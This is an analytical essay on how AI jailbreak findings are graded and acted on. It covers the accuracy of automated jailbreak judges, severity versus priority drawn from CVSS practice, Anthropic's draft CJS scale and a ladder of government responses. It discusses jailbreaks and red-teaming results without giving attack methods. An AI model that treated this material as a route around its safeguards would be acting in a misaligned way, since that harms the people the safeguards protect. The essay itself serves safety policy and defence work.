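The weaker judges did much worse than their accuracy suggests. JailbreakBench, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set. People had labelled only 73 of those 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been 78% accurate. About 35% of the answers that JailbreakBench labelled successful were failures according to the human labels. A developer using it to sort reports would waste a lot of effort on failed jailbreaks, and a researcher using it would report too many successes.

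JADES came from the same work as the first set of answers, which might have favoured it, but it also did best on the second. Both sets are in English. The labels record how far an answer fulfilled the request, so the study provides little evidence on whether judges could grade how harmful the answer was.

A leaderboard that relies on an automated judge can also undercount universal jailbreaks if the judge misses successful attempts. Suppose the judge misses 23% of successes, spread evenly over the requests, and never counts a failure as a success. A technique that worked on 95% of requests would then score about 73%, just below the 75% that Timm and colleagues require for "universal".

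Automated judges can also disagree with each other. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two of them on three samples of 120 answers. In one sample they agreed on 79% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance, given how often each gave each verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.36 for that sample and ranged from 0.33 to 0.59 across the three. The main judge also gave conflicting verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical prompts.

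The closest evidence on severity comes from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which had three leading language models grade the behaviour of AI agents on a numbered scale. Each model matched the researchers' reference grade more than 85% of the time. However, when a case deserved a 6 because a later step had made an earlier harmful action worse, all three models gave it a 4 every time. The reference grades came from the researchers' own scoring system, so the study doesn't measure agreement with human raters. The failure would still matter for jailbreaks, where the worst findings often combine several steps. Software seems good enough to sort out which reports are probably worth a person's time, but a person should assign the grade.

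### Severity and priority

Severity is how bad a flaw is, and priority is how soon someone should deal with it. Priority also depends on whether attackers are using the flaw, what it threatens and how hard it is to fix. FIRST says that CVSS measures only severity, but organisations used it to set priorities. According to Resilient Cyber, the US federal government relied mainly on CVSS base scores for years to set its repair deadlines.

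Deadlines based on severity stop helping when too many flaws are severe. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) counted around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview's release. If all of them were due within 30 days, a team responsible for them all would have to fix 50 a day, and the severity scores would give it little help in choosing which to fix first.

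Security teams have tried two remedies. Resilient Cyber reports that the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort of a CVSS-based strategy, but EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected system is to the organisation. It also reports that BOD 26-04, the directive that ended the CVSS-based federal deadlines, adopted SSVC, which leads the user through a series of questions to a recommended action. The data that SSVC needs is still incomplete. Resilient Cyber recommends using several methods together.

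Anthropic's scale mixes the two ideas. Capability gain and breadth describe severity, while Anthropic says that ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem, which is mostly a question of priority. Adding them hides the difference. Suppose four jailbreaks all receive a High grade:

| What else the developer knows | Sensible first step |
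|---|---|
| Criminals are already using it | Block it today, even if the block also stops many harmless requests |
| A researcher reported it privately, and the logs show no other use | Spend a few days on a more precise block |
| It works only on an old model that the developer will retire next week | Retire the model early |
| It also works on two competitors' models | Tell them before publishing anything |

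A developer would make better decisions if it recorded a jailbreak's severity and its known use separately instead of combining them into one score. It can check its own logs for evidence of use, whereas software makers usually can't see attacks on their customers' computers.

### From a grade to a response

Anthropic has promised a specific response only for the worst cases. In June it said it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it had confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class. Its example was a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banking systems. A developer should obviously act at that point, so the promise gives little indication of how Anthropic would respond to a jailbreak that could do the same next week. Anthropic also controls the timing, since it decides when the severity is confirmed.

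CNAS sets out a ladder of responses for the government to match to the risk:

1. The developer patches the jailbreak.
2. It corrects the safeguards more generally.
3. It restricts the model to people whose identity it has verified.
4. It cuts off public access.

The government can also protect likely targets, for instance by helping to secure their computer systems. CNAS doesn't specify which grade should lead to which step, and the steps differ greatly in how much they disrupt users. The patch for Amazon's finding caused more false alarms for programmers, whereas the withdrawal took the model away from everyone, including people who used it to defend networks.

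The steps also have to be in place before an emergency. The June order barred only foreign nationals, which resembles the third step, but it had the effect of the fourth because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. A developer with working identity checks could have kept the model available to many of its users.

Uncertainty about the grade matters most near the top of the ladder. Suppose that withdrawing a model costs its users $50 million a day, and that a jailbreak has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion attack each day it stays open. The expected loss from leaving the model up is $20 million a day, so withdrawal isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 million a day and withdrawal is clearly better. These numbers are invented, but the two chances differ by a factor of five, and CJS levels are meant to be several times apart, so a grader who is off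 by one level could cause the wrong decision. When the harm would be reversible, it makes sense to start with a step that is easy to undo and escalate if the evidence gets worse. For a jailbreak that yields instructions for a dangerous virus, waiting for better evidence could be worse than acting too soon.

Neither CJS nor the Forum's framework, both still drafts, appears to have become official policy, so governments have no official grade to act on for now. Anthropic wants developers and governments to use CJS to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, and it has promised to take part in the software-flaw clearinghouse set up by a US executive order of 2 June 2026.

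If a government attached penalties to a grade, everyone involved would fight harder over the scoring. A company with hundreds of millions of users would contest every point that could move a finding into the level that triggers withdrawal, and a competitor might argue for a higher score. A developer's own grade is good enough for scheduling its own patch, but nobody with a financial interest in the outcome should have the final say on a grade that can remove a product from the market.

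### Whether a low grade does harm

A critic could argue that publishing grades is worse than having none, because a developer that wants to avoid work can point to an industry standard that rates a finding Informational, and few readers will ask how anyone arrived at the score of zero. For Amazon's finding, the zero would rest on a test that Anthropic ran and described without giving the number of attempts, and the grade would make that judgement look like a measurement.

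The Forum's caution that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful is unlikely to be enough. FIRST has warned for years against treating CVSS as a measure of risk, but organisations have done so anyway. Of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues, 30% had never read the scale's documentation, so a caution that appears only in the documentation will miss many people who use the scores.

Somebody has to judge how serious a jailbreak is, with or without a scale. In June 2026 officials and Anthropic each decided how serious the finding was, and outsiders could see little of how either had done it. A published grade would have given critics a specific score to dispute, if it came with the four separate scores, the weaker models tested, the number of attempts and the grader's name. Where the evidence supports more than one grade, the grader should publish the range, such as CJS-0 to CJS-2,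 and say what evidence would settle the grade.

A developer is also sometimes right to leave a jailbreak unfixed. Every new block stops some harmless requests, and a developer that rushed to close every minor jailbreak would gradually make its model useless for ordinary security work. Simple rules can reduce the risk that nobody revisits a low grade. A developer could commit to answering every reporter and either fixing the flaw or explaining in writing why it won't, whatever the grade. It could also regrade old findings whenever it releases a more capable model, because a technique that exposed only well-known flaws in one model might expose new ones in the next.

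Four-fifths of the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed considered the scale useful, even though 85% thought it inconsistent. Both views may be right, since people can use a rough score to start a discussion without relying on it for the final decision. A rough score is much less suitable as an automatic trigger, and the more burdensome the response, the more evidence a government should demand beyond the grade.
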